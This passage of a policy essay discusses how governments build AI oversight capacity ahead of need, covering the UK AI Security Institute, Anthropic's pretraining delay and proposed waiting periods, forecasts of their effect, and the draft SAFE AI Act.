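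Some of the model's results carry over to public bodies more easily than others. The claim that knowledge improves prediction does not depend on profit, and neither does the idea that an organization's low expectations can prevent it from learning that those expectations are wrong. The result about how much a firm should invest does depend on profit. The analysis of entry also has no close equivalent for a regulator, since no rival can take over its job. A firm also chooses its own research budget, while a regulator that correctly predicts a danger still has to persuade someone else to fund the research.

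### Who pays before there is harm

Elected governments have weak incentives to spend on preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. It may be even harder to win votes by preparing for a kind of AI failure that has never happened than by preparing for floods and storms, which are familiar and have long records.

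Drug regulation fits this pattern, since Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 1962 only after thalidomide. The Office of Technology Assessment is another discouraging example, because Congress stopped funding expertise it already had.

In the testing-team example, the spending makes sense once p is slightly above 10%, so most such teams could turn out to be unnecessary. A minister who funded ten might have to defend nine that found nothing. Governments do sometimes pay early even so, and it helps if the spending has another benefit that voters or ministers can see, such as jobs, prestige or influence abroad.

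### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain began funding expertise on frontier AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the government announced a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. Eleven weeks later he reported that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. In November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

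Britain funded its AI Safety Institute because ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted the country to lead the international discussion, not because of an AI disaster. The institute shows that a government can pay for oversight before there is serious harm, but possibly only during a brief period of public excitement.

The institute grew to about 250 staff in little more than two years, but some of them were already trained. Its early technical leaders included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. Their experience probably saved the institute several years. A country without Britain's universities, AI companies and flexible pay might find this hard to copy.

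Access to models took longer than the first announcements suggested. In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Anthropic provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and later that year the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Even with willing companies, it took about a year to turn the promise into a working arrangement.

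By December 2026 AISI could do technically demanding work. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, which almost certainly needed OpenAI's help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another part of government, the National Cyber Security Centre, responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. AISI had listed cyberattacks among its subjects in 2023, so its founders foresaw fairly well that oversight would be needed in this area.

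However, the institute is a research organization inside a government department. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or its training records, and it cannot delay a release. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years after Labour took office, the institute's access still depends on agreements with developers.

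Whether this counts as building capacity ahead of need depends on the need. The institute was ready in time to measure what a new model can do to a computer network. It had the people, the access and a test that could distinguish one generation of models from the next. But Britain still has no law for stopping a dangerous model, although it has set up the institute. The hospitals and companies that now have to reassess their security were not prepared in advance either, because the capability already existed when they were warned.

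The European Union passed a law first and was still recruiting experts when its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Britain set up its institute first, which is probably better for learning, because staff could make mistakes before anything legally depended on their judgement. But companies have less reason to cooperate with a body that can't compel them, and the institute could lose access to a company's next model if a finding embarrassed that company. It is hard to say how much safer Britain is for having started early, because there is no comparable country without such an institute.

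### Slowing AI to gain time

If institutions can't learn faster, slower AI progress would also narrow the gap. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that governments and industry may need the option to gain time, partly to strengthen oversight. They added that the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development as a whole do not yet exist, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

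Anthropic took a first step in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision; the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing new capabilities to safety-related work. One reader of the announcement asked whether this was a real pause or a normal gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily determine.

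Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the process in which each model helps build a better one. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend.

Forecasters expect the training delay to have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which models how AI may speed up its own development. The project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods do more, because they would apply to every new model:

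| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results agree fairly well with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the same project's model. Lifland also calls his figures highly uncertain.

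Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates his proposals would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Lifland also favours a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. They disagree partly about how long it will take to learn to build powerful AI safely. Lifland thinks it will take many years, which is far longer than the American lead over China.

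A four-month delay is also short compared with the time it takes to build oversight capacity. The UK institute needed slightly longer than that for one test network, and new technical staff may need two years to settle in, about six times as long.

Waiting periods could still help evaluators by giving them time with each model before its developer uses it to build the next one. In 14 days they could rerun existing tests. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. This benefit depends on evaluators having access from the first day. The 14-day rule also restricts only Anthropic's research on new capabilities, so it gives no extra time to others, such as a hospital that buys the model.

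### Whether institutions would use the time

Extra time helps an institution build capacity only if the institution uses it for that purpose. Amodei makes this point about his own company, writing that developers must use the time wisely. Anthropic moved staff to safety work during its delay, but a regulator with an unchanged budget, unfilled vacancies and no plan for the extra six weeks would spend them on its usual work. It might do less if slower progress made AI seem less urgent to the ministers who fund it.

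Europe's experience supports this worry. The AI Act gave the Commission a year to prepare for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, but its scientific panel had no members for most of that time.

Slower change would help even a passive institution a little, because its knowledge would stay useful longer. If the interval between records doubled to about 15 weeks, some audits that take three months would come out before the next record-setting model. But this requires the whole industry to slow down. If only the most careful company does, auditors may learn a great deal about its models while its competitors release stronger ones.

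A government that planned to gain time for oversight by slowing AI would first need some capable overseers to enforce the slowdown. To check that a company is keeping to a waiting period, someone has to see which models its researchers are using and recognize when a supposedly routine task contributes to the next model. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

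The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, illustrates the difficulty of building oversight capacity ahead of need. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, and Representative Sara Jacobs described the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also let the government's centre for testing AI models, which still had no permanent director in early November, enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities.

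The Commerce Secretary's power to halt dangerous models by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. At the recent pace, about ten record-setting models would appear before the evaluators started work. The delay would be easier to defend if Congress paid for recruitment as soon as the law passed. Someone hired in the first month would then have almost a year and a half of experience when the new powers began. If the money arrived with the powers, the centre would have to start enforcing the law while training its staff.
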